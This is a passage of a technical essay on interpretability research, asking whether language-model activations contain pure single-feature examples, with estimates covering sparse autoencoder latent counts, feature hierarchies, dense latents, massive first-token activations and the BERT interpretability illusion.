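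A chance of 2 in a billion is not hopeless for a common feature. Take 10¹³ tokens of text, roughly what a large language model sees in training, and L = 20. A feature that is active on one token in a thousand occurs ten billion times, so we would expect about 20 pure examples. A feature that is active on one token in a billion occurs 10,000 times, and its expected number of pure examples is 0.00002. The odds against finding even one are about 50,000 to 1. (In the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used, this feature would appear about eight times in total.)

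The expected number of pure examples is the number of occurrences times e⁻ᴸ, so it reaches one when L equals the natural logarithm of the number of occurrences. This happens at L = 23 for the common feature and L = 9.2 for the rare one. A million times as many occurrences therefore makes up for only about 14 more active features. An expectation of one isn't enough, because separability requires a pure example for every feature, and 37 percent of features with that expectation would have none.

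### Inputs differ in how many features they activate

Independence is a poor assumption for language, and dropping it can greatly change the answer. Suppose L varies across inputs, so that some are simple and others are crowded. The chance that a feature is active alone is then the average of e⁻ᴸ over inputs, which is at least as large as e⁻ᴸ at the average L. Very simple inputs dominate this average. If 99 percent of inputs had L = 20 and 1 percent had L = 2, the chance would be about 1 in 740.

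A smoother version draws L from a gamma distribution, a standard distribution for positive quantities. A larger shape parameter k means less variation. If L has a mean of 20, the average of e⁻ᴸ is (1 + 20/k)⁻ᵏ.

| Shape k | Standard deviation of L | Chance that the feature is alone |
|---|---|---|
| No variation | 0 | 1 in 485 million |
| 50 | 2.8 | 1 in 20 million |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1 in 1 million |
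| 10 | 6.3 | 1 in 59,000 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 1 in 121 |

All five rows have the same mean. In the last row, inputs with L below 5 make up 9 percent of the total but supply 97 percent of the pure examples. The average number of active features is therefore a poor guide by itself to how common pure examples are, which depends mostly on how often the number is very low.

L also has to be low on the inputs where feature i is active. If the only simple inputs are line breaks and list markers, they may provide pure examples of the features that represent them, but not of a feature that represents contract law.

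### Features that exclude one another

Some features can't occur together. For example, a word in a French sentence is not usually also in a German one. When one such feature is active, the features it excludes no longer count towards L, so it is more likely to be active alone. If a feature for computer code rules out other features that would have contributed 5 to an L of 20, its chance of being alone rises by a factor of e⁵, or about 150.

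Mutual exclusion within a group makes features outside it less likely to be active alone. Suppose there are many rare language features whose individual frequencies add up to 90 percent. If they were independent, all of them would be absent on about 41 percent of inputs. If no two are ever active together, they cover more inputs, and all of them are absent on only 10 percent. If every input has exactly one language, no feature outside the group can ever be active alone.

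The board game Othello is an extreme case. Researchers have trained small language models on transcripts of Othello games and read the state of the board from the activations. The board has 64 squares, and each is empty, black or white. If a model had one feature for each state of each square, it would have 192 features. Exactly 64 of them would be active in every position, so no feature would ever be active alone. If all contributions had the same length, every activation would have a purity score of 1/64, or about 0.016.

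A model might instead represent an empty square by the absence of any feature. The number of active features would then equal the number of discs on the board. An Othello game starts with four discs and none ever leaves the board, so at least four features would always be active and a pure example would still be impossible. Similarly, each of Donoho and Stodden's Swimmer images contains all four limbs, so none is a pure example.

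Text may also have exhaustive groups. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) suggest in *Sparse but Wrong* that the activation at the token "Canada" might be a sum of features for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". Most words have a part of speech and a first letter. If a network uses a feature for each part of speech and each first letter, every ordinary word activates at least two features, in addition to any for its meaning.

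### Features that require one another

If a network has one feature for dogs in general and another for what distinguishes labradors, the labrador feature is never active alone, because every labrador is also a dog. More data won't produce a pure example of the labrador feature, though it eventually would for a feature that is only rarely active alone.

Here, a method that relies on separability predictably returns a sum of features in place of a single feature. Let the dog feature be (1, 0) and the labrador feature (0, 1), and let the data be (1, 0) for a dog of unspecified breed and (1, 1) for a labrador. Successive projection selects (1, 1) first because it is the longest, and (1, 0) second. The second vector is the dog feature, but the first is the sum of dog and labrador, which is 45 degrees away from the labrador feature.

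The error would be smaller if the dog feature were sometimes weak when the labrador feature is strong. If some labrador inputs had three units of labrador for each unit of dog, the purest of them would lie 18 degrees from the labrador direction. Longer chains increase the error. If animal, dog and labrador contribute equally and at right angles to one another, the purest labrador input has a purity score of 1/3 and lies 55 degrees from the labrador direction.

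Decode Research's software guide *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data* warns that an SAE may encode a parent feature and a child feature in a hierarchy as a single latent when the child always occurs with its parent.

### Counts from GPT-2

A network's true features are unknown, so researchers have counted active SAE latents instead. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) examined 2,000 activations from layer 1 of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, using ten-token prompts. Among activations that the SAE reconstructed well, about 21 latents were active on average, and the counts varied little from that average.

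With independent features, L = 21 would make the chance of being alone about 8 in 10 billion. The narrow distribution also leaves little room for the very simple inputs that could raise this chance. A sample of 2,000 is large enough to rule out a case like the last row of the table, which would have produced about 17 pure examples, but far too small to distinguish a chance of 1 in 59,000 from 1 in 485 million.

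Activations look purer when judged by the sizes of the coefficients than by the number of active latents. On average, the strongest latent accounted for about 49 percent of the latent activation norm and the second for about 10 percent, with the rest spread fairly evenly over the others. If these are shares of the summed contributions, the average purity score was 0.49, compared with 0.05 if all 21 latents had contributed equally.

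A score of 0.49 is still far from pure. The active latents' directions also overlapped, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18 between the strongest latent and the others and 0.29 over all pairs. Combining these averages gives a rough estimate of 26 degrees for the angle between a typical activation and the direction of its strongest latent. A search for pure examples would look for the purest activations rather than typical ones.

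The same paper has some evidence against independence. Giglemiani and colleagues built artificial activations from SAE latents and tested whether GPT-2 responded to them as it does to real ones. They moved a real activation towards a target in 100 small steps and recorded the step at which the final layer changed fastest. For real targets, this happened at step 41 on average. For targets made by swapping each active latent for another of similar frequency, it happened at step 50, close to step 52 for random points. When they also chose latents that overlapped in the way real active latents do, it happened at step 43.

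So the latents in a real activation don't seem to be drawn independently. Adjusting the step size for the distance to the target removed most of the difference between the two kinds of artificial activation, though both still differed from real activations. The experiment doesn't show whether the dependence makes simple inputs more common.

### Counts from newer models

Counts from newer models don't settle the matter, because the people who train an SAE largely choose how many latents are active. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. They trained the SAEs to target averages of 10, 50, 100 or 150 active latents. Google's model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* labels averages of 10 to 20 "small" and 60 to 150 "large".

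If features activate independently, an active feature has about a 5 in 100,000 chance of being the only one when an average of 10 are active, and about a 7 in 10⁶⁶ chance when the average is 150. This difference, a factor of more than 10⁶⁰, comes from a training setting.

Other recent counts fall in the same range:

- *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses SAEs with only 10 to 20 active latents for every layer of Gemma 3 27B.
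- *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the standard SAEs for the earlier Gemma 2 models, which average close to 100.
- The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, trained SAEs for seven models of the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families that keep the 50 or 100 largest coefficients of each activation.

Several of these SAEs would also hide simple inputs if there were any. An SAE that always keeps the 50 largest coefficients will usually report 50 active latents even if the network used one feature, although 49 of the coefficients might then be small. McDougall and colleagues used a penalty of

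λ(2/T)(n − T)²

where n is the number of active latents, T is the target and λ sets the strength. As written, this penalises an activation for having too few active latents as well as too many. With a target of 100, an activation with a single active latent incurs a penalty of 196λ, and one with 100 incurs none.

The Qwen Team also filtered out activations of extreme length, which often came from the first token of a sequence. A first token has no preceding text, so it would be a natural place to look for activations with few active features.

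Other designs, such as the BatchTopK SAE, are better suited to the question. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest coefficients across a whole batch of inputs, so it can use fewer latents for simpler inputs. A histogram of how many latents it activates per token, over billions of tokens, would be much more informative than another average.

### Why a low count can be misleading

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give a strong reason not to trust the SAEs with the lowest counts, whose activations look closest to pure. When an SAE has fewer active latents than there are active features, blending features that occur together lowers its training loss.

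One of their examples has two features at right angles, each with coefficient 1 when active, and an SAE limited to one active latent at a time. Only the first feature is active on 40 percent of inputs, both are active on another 40 percent, and neither is active on the remaining 20 percent. If the latents match the true features, the SAE reconstructs the first kind of input perfectly but misses one feature whenever both are present, for an average squared error of 0.4. If the first latent is instead a 60:40 blend of the two features, the error falls to about 0.15. Each nonzero activation then looks pure because it has exactly one active latent, but half of these activations contain two features, and the latent's direction matches neither feature.

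The effect also appeared in a larger simulation with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE limited to an average of 5 active latents reached a squared error of 2.73 by blending features, whereas the correct dictionary with the same limit had an error of 4.88. Every latent in the SAE was affected.

To estimate how many latents should be active on average in a real model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the average overlap between dictionary directions, because blending the same feature into many latents makes them more alike. In their simulations, the overlap was lowest at the true count. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they estimate that about 200 to 250 latents should be active on average, while most publicly available SAEs have fewer than 100. At L = 200, if features activate independently, the chance that an active feature is alone is about 10⁻⁸⁷.

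The estimate is uncertain because the overlap was nearly flat over a wide range of counts in one layer, and the authors consider the method better at ruling out counts that are too low than at finding the best one. A separate test gives the estimate some support, since the SAEs were best at detecting known concepts at around the same counts. In the simulations, one common type of SAE settled near the true count of 11 across a wide range of penalty strengths, which is some evidence that the trainer's choices don't entirely determine the count.

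### A benchmark with known features

The calculation is more definite for artificial data, where the true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations for testing SAEs. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and on average 34 features are active. The specified activation rates range from 0.4 for the most common feature to 0.0005 for the rarest.

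*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes 10,880 features arranged in 128 trees and another 5,504 that belong to no tree. Each tree has three levels below its root, and every feature above the bottom level has four children, so a tree contains 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features. A child can be active only when its parent is, and at most one child of any parent can be active at a time.

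The data are therefore not separable. Every feature in the trees except the 128 roots can be active only when its parent is, so 10,752 features, or 66 percent of all features, can never be active alone. Half of all features are at the bottom of a tree, and each of these is always active with three others. The generator scales a child's coefficient with its parent's, and typical coefficients are all between 4 and 5, so the best purity score for a bottom feature is usually around 0.25.

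Root and unattached features can be active alone, so a sample is pure if one of them is its only active feature. The specified rates add up to about 8.2 for the roots and 4.5 for the unattached features. If we ignore the weak random correlations that the benchmark adds, the chance that all of them are inactive is about 2 in a million. This is slightly lower than e⁻¹²·⁷, the approximation for small rates, because the most common roots are active so often. It is more likely that exactly one of them is active, but most active roots also have an active child, so about one sample in 100,000 is pure.

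That is far more than you would expect from the average count. If all the features were independent and 34 were active on average, exactly one would be active on only about 6 samples in 10¹⁴. The difference comes from the hierarchy, because a whole tree is inactive whenever its root is. The hierarchy therefore rules out pure examples for two thirds of the features but makes them much more common for the rest.

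The documentation for Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench* recommends training on 200 million samples. About 2,000 of these would be pure, and in roughly four fifths of those the only active feature would be an unattached one. That is an average of 0.3 pure samples per unattached feature, so only about a quarter of the unattached features would have at least one. About two dozen of the most common roots would also have one. In total, fewer than a tenth of the 16,384 features would have a pure example in the training data.

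These numbers follow from settings that the designers chose, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features, or the right amount of hierarchy and correlation, for a language model. The benchmark therefore can't be used to estimate how common pure examples are in real activations. However, most of its features never occur alone and can still be detected. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained linear classifiers with the correct labels on the 4,096 most common features, and the classifiers reached an average F1 score of 0.97, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. About 97 percent of those features are children in a tree and have no pure examples.

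Without labels, the best SAEs reached an F1 score of about 0.88. Their directions were less accurate, with an average cosine similarity of 0.79 to the matching true features. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so training rewarded them for blending features. This may have reduced the directions' accuracy more than the lack of pure examples did.

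## Can an example be pure when some directions are almost always active?

Some properties have a value at every token, such as the token's position in its sentence or the model's confidence in its next-token prediction. If a network represents such a property along a fixed direction, that direction contributes to nearly every activation, and collecting more data won't produce an input without it.

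SAEs do learn latents that look like this. The fullest study of them is *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, by Sun, Stolfo and colleagues. It mostly covers published SAEs with about 16,000 latents per layer, trained on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model whose activations have 2,304 entries. The SAE for the last layer, layer 25, has roughly 105 dense latents, each active on more than 10 percent of tokens, so an average token activates at least ten of them.

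### What dense latents respond to

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues used automatic tests to sort dense latents into six classes.

| Class | What the latents follow | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or input | Rank correlation above 0.4 with that distance |
| Context binding | The current topic within a text | Pushing activations along the direction changes what the model writes about |
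| Entropy regulation | How uncertain the model is about the next token | Removing the direction changes the uncertainty |
| Next letter | The first letter of the coming token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens that the latent most promotes, or most suppresses, share a first letter |
| Part of speech | Whether a word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | In early layers, this predicts many of the latents with a score of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect |
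| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75, but no clear meaning |

The entropy latents lie in directions that barely affect any token's score directly. Before computing the scores, the model divides the activation by a measure of its length, so a large component in one of these directions shrinks the other components and makes the prediction less certain. Removing one pair of latents made the model more certain, and the effect was much smaller when the researchers held the divisor fixed. Other latents of this class had almost no effect on uncertainty.

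The meaning of a context-binding latent depends on the text, so even a pure example of one would show only what it stands for in that text. One pair in layer 12 switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. The researchers pushed the model towards one latent or the other and used a second model to judge which latent's passages the continuation resembled. For the pairs that steered best, the judgment was inconclusive in 2 to 5 percent of cases when the passages came from the same text, but in 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts.

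### Are they in the network or only in the SAE?

Dense latents seem to come from the activations themselves, though many researchers used to dismiss them as noise or as a side effect of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested this by removing the subspace spanned by the dense latents of a layer 25 SAE from every activation and training a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents, although it should have learned them again if the training procedure were the cause. When the researchers instead removed the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE still learned many dense ones. Both results held for two dictionary sizes, and longer training didn't make dense latents go away.

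The experiment ties dense latents to a particular part of the activations, but it doesn't show that each one is a feature. The control removed the same number of latents but presumably much less variance, since ordinary latents are rarely active. The researchers suspect that some dense latents are noisy blends of rarer features, and they could explain fewer than half of the dense latents. A workshop precursor to the study, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that SAEs trained from different random starting points agree on the dense subspace but not on the individual latents within it. The evidence for the subspace is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one direction.

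Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) offers some support from a dictionary that reconstructs the outputs of a model's feed-forward blocks instead of its activations. It gives plausible interpretations for six of the ten most frequently active features. These ten remained even though the dictionary had 30 million features, which left plenty of room to split them into rarer ones.

The best evidence that dense latents are artefacts is that an SAE works nearly as well without them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained SAEs with an added penalty term that grows with the square of how often each latent is active. On activations from Gemma 2 9B, this largely eliminated dense latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse. They also found that automatic explanations worked less well for latents that were active more often.

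However, a dictionary can lower a squared penalty just by splitting a common latent into several rarer ones. A latent that is active on 40 percent of tokens adds 0.4², or 0.16, to the sum of squares. Four latents that each cover a quarter of those tokens add only 0.04 in total. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they may simply have split uninterpretable latents in this way. A reader commenting on their write-up, *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, objects that such splitting could take the dictionary further from the model's own features.

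The retraining experiment seems the stronger evidence, because it changed the activations, whereas the penalty changed only how an SAE decomposes them. The dispute has limited bearing on whether examples are pure. If a latent is active on 40 percent of tokens because it blends many rare features, then some rare feature is active on most of those tokens, and their activations are still mixtures. Dense latents would be compatible with pure examples only if they responded to noise.

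### Why they come in opposite pairs

Most dense latents, especially those active on more than 30 percent of tokens, have a partner that points in almost exactly the opposite direction. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found such pairs in both GPT-2 and Gemma, and in two types of SAE. The two latents in a pair are never active together, so they act like the positive and negative halves of one number.

An SAE with nonnegative coefficients needs two latents to represent a quantity on both sides of zero, but it can also move the zero point by changing the constant b. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) works out when a second latent helps for data that vary along a single line. Because training penalises the sum of the coefficients, the best b is the median, which has the smallest average distance to the data. If the variable is at its minimum on more than half of inputs,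 the median is that minimum and one latent is enough. If it is above its minimum more than half the time, the median lies inside the range, and the SAE needs a latent for each side.

Suppose a variable takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often. The average coefficient is 2 with b at 0 and 1.2 with b at 2, so two latents give a lower average than one. Now suppose the variable is 0 on 60 percent of inputs and takes each of the other values on 10 percent. The average coefficient is then 1 with b at 0 and 1.6 with b at 2, so one latent is better.

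This fits the observation that dense latents are active on at most about half of tokens. It also means that a latent's frequency can understate how common its variable is, since a latent active on 45 percent of tokens may represent only one side of a variable that is away from its median on 90 percent. Dorrell reports that the pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative coefficients. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows the same result on artificial data, where one signed latent replaces two opposite ones.

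Opposite pairs also hinder a search for extreme rays, because a dictionary with even one exactly opposite pair fails the half-space test.

### Purity up to a background

If a network always encodes position or uncertainty, no activation is exactly pure. An activation can still look pure in an SAE, because neither of the two latents for a variable is active when that variable is close to its median. But this would require every such variable to be close to its median at once. With 50 independent variables, each close to its median on a fifth of tokens, the chance is about 1 in 10³⁵.

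It is more useful to ask whether an input has only one active feature apart from this background. Let B be a subspace of k dimensions that contains the background, and let u₁, …, uₖ be unit vectors at right angles to one another that span it. The linear model becomes

x = b + c₁u₁ + … + cₖuₖ + z₁w₁ + … + zᵣwᵣ + error

where the background coordinates c can be positive or negative, and the w's are now only the other features. An input is pure up to B if exactly one z is nonzero. For a graded version, let P be the operation that removes the part of a vector lying in B:

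Pv = v − (u₁·v)u₁ − … − (uₖ·v)uₖ

purity score up to B = |zᵢPwᵢ| / (|z₁Pw₁| + … + |zᵣPwᵣ|)

A large enough background B could make almost any input look pure, so anyone who calls an example pure relative to B should specify what B contains and how many dimensions it has. The 10 percent threshold for dense latents is a convention, and a lower one would put more features into the background.

### Constant and varying backgrounds

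A background that is the same on every input does little harm, because it is part of b. It shifts all the data by the same amount, which preserves the corners, and subtracting b removes it. The only difficulty is estimating b, and the average activation is not a safe estimate because it also includes the average amount of every feature.

A varying background turns each pure point into a spread of points. If one background coordinate ranges from −1 to 1, the point becomes a line segment with two ends. Two coordinates that vary independently make it a rectangle with four corners, and k coordinates make it a box with 2ᵏ corners. All of these corners can be extreme points of the data. For k = 50, each feature would have about 10¹⁵ corners, roughly a hundred times the 10¹³ tokens that a large model is trained on. The data could not cover all these corners, and many mixtures would be extreme only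 because no other inputs surrounded their combination of background values.

A single background coordinate can make successive projection choose the wrong inputs. This can happen with the earlier features w₁ = (2, 0) and w₂ = (1, 2) and their midpoint when an added third coordinate is 3 on some inputs and −3 on others.

| Data point | Composition apart from background | Length at the start | Length after round one |
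|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 3) | pure w₁ | 3.61 | 2.09 |
| (2, 0, −3) | pure w₁ | 3.61 | 3.08 |
| (1, 2, 3) | pure w₂ | 3.74 | 0 |
| (1, 2, −3) | pure w₂ | 3.74 | 3.59 |
| (1.5, 1, 3) | half of each | 3.50 | 1.04 |
| (1.5, 1, −3) | half of each | 3.50 | 3.18 |

Two points tie for longest at the start, and we let the algorithm pick (1, 2, 3). In round two it picks (1, 2, −3), another example of w₂ with the opposite background. Even a mixture is longer in that round than either pure example of w₁. An algorithm told to find two features would stop after round two, having found w₂ twice and missed w₁. Deleting the third coordinate from every point restores the original problem, which the algorithm solves.

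### Projecting the background out

In a real network, the equivalent of deleting that coordinate is replacing each activation x with P(x − b). If most of the about 105 dense latents at layer 25 form opposite pairs, they span somewhat more than 50 of the 2,304 dimensions. P depends on the dense subspace and not on the individual latents, so it helps that SAEs agree on that subspace. Each layer may need its own P, since Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found that the early, middle and final layers have different dense subspaces.

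The effect on a typical feature is small. On average, a random direction in d dimensions has k/d of its squared length inside a given k-dimensional subspace. For 50 of 2,304 dimensions, that is 2.2 percent. Losing that share makes the feature about 1 percent shorter and puts the direction recovered from a pure example about 8.5 degrees from the true one.

A feature aligned with the background loses far more. If it makes an angle θ with B, it loses a share cos²θ of its squared length, which is half at 45 degrees, 88 percent at 20 degrees, and all of it if the feature lies inside B. At 20 degrees only a third of its length remains, so the same error in the activation turns the recovered direction about three times as far as it would at full length.

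Some overlap seems likely. Only 21 of the 114 next-letter latents in layer 25 are dense. One for tokens that start with "c" is active on 14 percent of tokens, and one for tokens that start with "cu" is active on 0.6 percent. If the rarer latent's direction includes much of the common one's, projection removes what they share and leaves only what distinguishes "cu" tokens from others that start with "c".

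Projection also discards information that the model uses, as the experiments on uncertainty and topic show. A list of features recovered from projected activations would omit these background features, so researchers would need another method to find them.

In return, each remaining feature has fewer others active alongside it. At layer 25, the dense latents contribute at least 10 to L, the average number of other active features. If features were independent, removing the dense latents would multiply the chance that a given feature is alone by more than 20,000. That chance could still be tiny, though, because dozens of other latents remain active.

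### First tokens are the longest vectors

Successive projection starts with the longest vector, and in many language models that vector comes from the first token of a text, whatever the token is. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a few entries of a few activations are far larger than the rest. (The paper uses "activation" to mean a single entry, not the whole vector.) In Llama 2 7B, the largest entry averages 2,557 in magnitude, while the median is about 0.2. The large values appear in the same two entries of the vector, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline.

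These values barely depend on the text. Setting four of them to zero ruined the model's predictions, but setting them to their averages changed almost nothing, so they act as a constant that the network stores at a few positions. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on other models. For Gemma 2 2B, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 8.05 to 101.73 when they set the values to zero and stayed at 8.05 when they used the averages. In some models, even setting the values to zero had little effect. For Gemma 3 12B, it raised perplexity only from 5.49 to 5.52.

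First tokens are excellent examples by the purity score. The two large entries give a first-token activation in Llama 2 7B a length of nearly 3,000, compared with perhaps 20 for an ordinary one. Even if its other contributions added up to five times an ordinary length, its score for this one direction would be about 0.97. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, put every vocabulary item in first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, and at least 98 percent became outliers of this kind. In Llama 2 7B, the outliers had cosine similarities close to 1 with one another. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the first token's direction becomes almost independent of the input after a single layer.

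Researchers can check this direction against the network's weights. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the outliers in Llama 3.2 1B to one entry of the input to an early feed-forward block. In their example, that entry was 8.8 for the first token, and every other entry was below 2 in magnitude. When they gave the block random inputs, outliers appeared if they moved the largest value into that entry, but not if they moved it into either of two other entries. As the entry grows, the block's output approaches a fixed direction that is within a third of a degree of one column of its weight matrix. The explanation by Sun, Canziani and colleagues treats one step of the block as nearly linear, but Mao and colleagues dispute this part because they found it approximately true in only one of six models.

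So the network's activations do include nearly pure examples of one feature, but these make other features harder to find. If two first-token vectors of length 3,000 differ in direction by just one degree, removing the first vector's direction from the second leaves a remainder of length about 52, more than twice the length of an ordinary activation. Successive projection could select such tokens for several rounds before it selected any ordinary text.

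Researchers can discard first tokens without losing much information. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the activation at the first position doesn't depend on later text, so if every text begins with the same marker, that activation is always the same vector. But Sun, Chen and colleagues also found outliers at punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of" in several models. A limit on vector length, like the filter the Qwen Team used, is therefore safer than dropping only the first position.

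Some networks may not need the filter, because the outliers depend on the architecture. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model with an extra normalisation step after each block, the largest value fell from 3,818 to 520, and perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. Within a network, the outliers usually appear in early layers and fade near the end.

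## Are maximally activating examples nearly pure?

Activations at first tokens are nearly pure, but they all point in much the same direction. For any other feature, the natural candidates for pure examples are its maximally activating examples, the inputs on which a neuron or latent takes its largest values. Researchers collect these for most of the dictionaries they publish because they are the usual evidence for what a latent means.

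*AdaptiveK* (2025) describes the standard procedure, which is to run a corpus through the model, compute the latent's coefficient on each text, and keep the K segments where it is highest. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) shows examples from the top 20 inputs for each latent it discusses from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. Ranking images also requires choosing how to combine activations, because a network may compute one for each small patch. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) ranks images by the latent's average over all patches. If an object activates the latent at strength 10 on 5 percent of the patches and nowhere else, the average is 0.5, so the image ranks below one where a faint texture activates the latent at strength 1 on every patch.

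Maximally activating examples look pure partly because they often share one obvious property. Their large coefficients also make them purer, but only if the other features' contributions grow more slowly than the target feature's. If those other contributions always added up to 10, the purity score would rise from 0.17 at a coefficient of 2 to 0.75 at a coefficient of 30. If they instead grow in proportion to the target's coefficient, as a dog feature's might with a labrador feature's, the score stays the same however strong the example is.

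### What the ranking ignores

Three invented inputs show how ranking by strength can go wrong. All directions have length one, and the reading is the inner product of the activation with the target's direction.

| Input | Target's coefficient | Other active features | Reading | Purity score for the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | One with coefficient 8, at a right angle to the target | 10 | 0.56 |
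| B | 4 | None | 4 | 1 |
| C | 0 | Three with coefficient 8, each with a cosine similarity of 0.25 to the target | 6 | 0 |

The pure example ranks last. Input A ranks first because its companion feature is at a right angle to the target and so doesn't change the reading, but A's activation points 39 degrees away from the target. Input C doesn't contain the target at all, but each of its features overlaps with the target's direction and adds 8 × 0.25 = 2 to the reading. Overlaps of this size are realistic, since the strongest latent in GPT-2 had an average cosine similarity of 0.18 with the other active latents.

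An SAE can suppress false readings by subtracting an offset and setting negative results to zero. With an offset of 5, the three readings become 5, 0 and 1, so the latent doesn't fire on the pure example but still fires on C. A trained encoder can reduce these errors by using a different direction from the one in the dictionary, but no linear detector can cancel the interference from every combination of features once enough are active.

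Searching a large corpus for the highest reading also selects for interference. Suppose the feature's coefficient and the interference are independent and normally distributed. Any excess over the average reading is then split between them, on average, in proportion to their variances. Interference makes up half the excess if the variances are equal, and a tenth if the coefficient's standard deviation is three times that of the interference.

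### Stronger activations fit the proposed meaning better

Most published evidence concerns false readings like C's, and it suggests that strong examples have fewer of them. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of their training tokens. Arabic script accounted for 25 percent of the tokens that barely activated the latent and 98 percent of those on which its coefficient was above 5. An annotator who didn't know whether examples came from latents or neurons also scored examples from 11 evenly spaced ranges of activation strength, and the stronger examples fitted the proposed meanings better. One possible explanation they give for the poorer fit of weak examples is that a learned direction may be at a slight angle to the true feature, which would mostly affect weak activations.

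Templeton and colleagues found the same pattern in four latents that they had chosen for their clear meanings. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 activating inputs for each latent fitted its proposed meaning. The inputs that activated each latent most strongly all fitted well. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also activated weakly on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. Interference could explain these weak activations, but they could also be genuine if the network uses a feature's strength to represent confidence or relatedness.

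Newer tests compare weak and strong examples more systematically. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed people four inputs that activated a latent about equally strongly and one that didn't activate it, and asked them to find the odd one out. Across 56 latents from a small language model, people were right 65 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. They were right 78 percent of the time when the activating inputs came from the strongest tenths of the latent's range. In a second test, all five inputs activated the latent, but one came from a different tenth of the range. When four inputs came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, a language model picked the weak one 51 percent of the time, so weak and strong examples of the same latent often differ visibly.

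Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, describe a latent that responds to documentation inside Python code in the top seven tenths of its range, and to many other kinds of text below that. They tried to remove such weak, mixed activations by forcing every coefficient to be 0 or 1. The average latent became easier to interpret, but the dictionary also gained uninterpretable latents that were active very often, one on more than half of tokens. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the mixed information had moved into these latents.

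All of these tests measure selectivity. When the Arabic latent is strongly active, the text is almost certainly Arabic, but the 98 percent figure doesn't measure what else is active on the same token. In one of the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, one latent responds to tourist attractions, including the Golden Gate Bridge, and another to transport infrastructure, including bridges. A sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge could strongly activate both, so it wouldn't be a pure example of either. *From What to How* (2025), a study of the image model CLIP, reports that latents with stronger top activations tend to be easier to interpret. This is even further from a measure of purity, because it compares different latents instead of different inputs to one latent.

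In one case that Bricken and colleagues report, the latent for DNA is the only one active by the end of a long DNA sequence. The tokens there have a purity score of 1, at least according to a dictionary of 4,096 latents for a one-layer model. This is plausible, because a string of the letters A, C, G and T contains little that would activate latents for grammar or topic. We can tell that these tokens are pure only from the list of latents active on them, because a high coefficient on the DNA latent wouldn't rule out other active latents.

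### The interpretability illusion

Top examples can also suggest the wrong meaning, because they may share another feature as well as the target. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this by running 624,712 sentences from four text collections through BERT, an earlier Google language model, and using one final-layer activation per sentence. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date. Those from novels described characters pulling out objects such as a document or a business card.

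Neuron 221 was typical. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80 percent of the top-ten lists for neurons, compared with 14 percent of lists of random sentences. But the patterns changed with the source, and neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Lists for random directions had patterns about as often as those for neurons, at 82 percent, so a clear pattern among the top examples is little evidence that a direction is a feature.

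Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of the data. Each collection occupies its own region of activation space, and sentences with similar activations tend to be similar in many ways. The top sentences from one collection are often close neighbours, and annotators notice what those sentences have in common. Impurity also contributes, since a sentence usually involves several concepts and the top sentences may share concepts that the neuron doesn't encode. Annotators' readiness to see patterns is a third source of error.

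Differences in length don't seem to matter much, since most activations had a length of about 14 and dividing each by its length left the top lists mostly unchanged. Outliers matter more. The 1 percent of Quora sentences farthest from the others filled 48 percent of the places in the top-ten lists, and a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the lists of 56 neurons. A sentence can be a pure example of at most one feature, so this question can't be a pure example for 56 different directions. But the illusion persisted after the researchers removed the most distant 10 percent of sentences.

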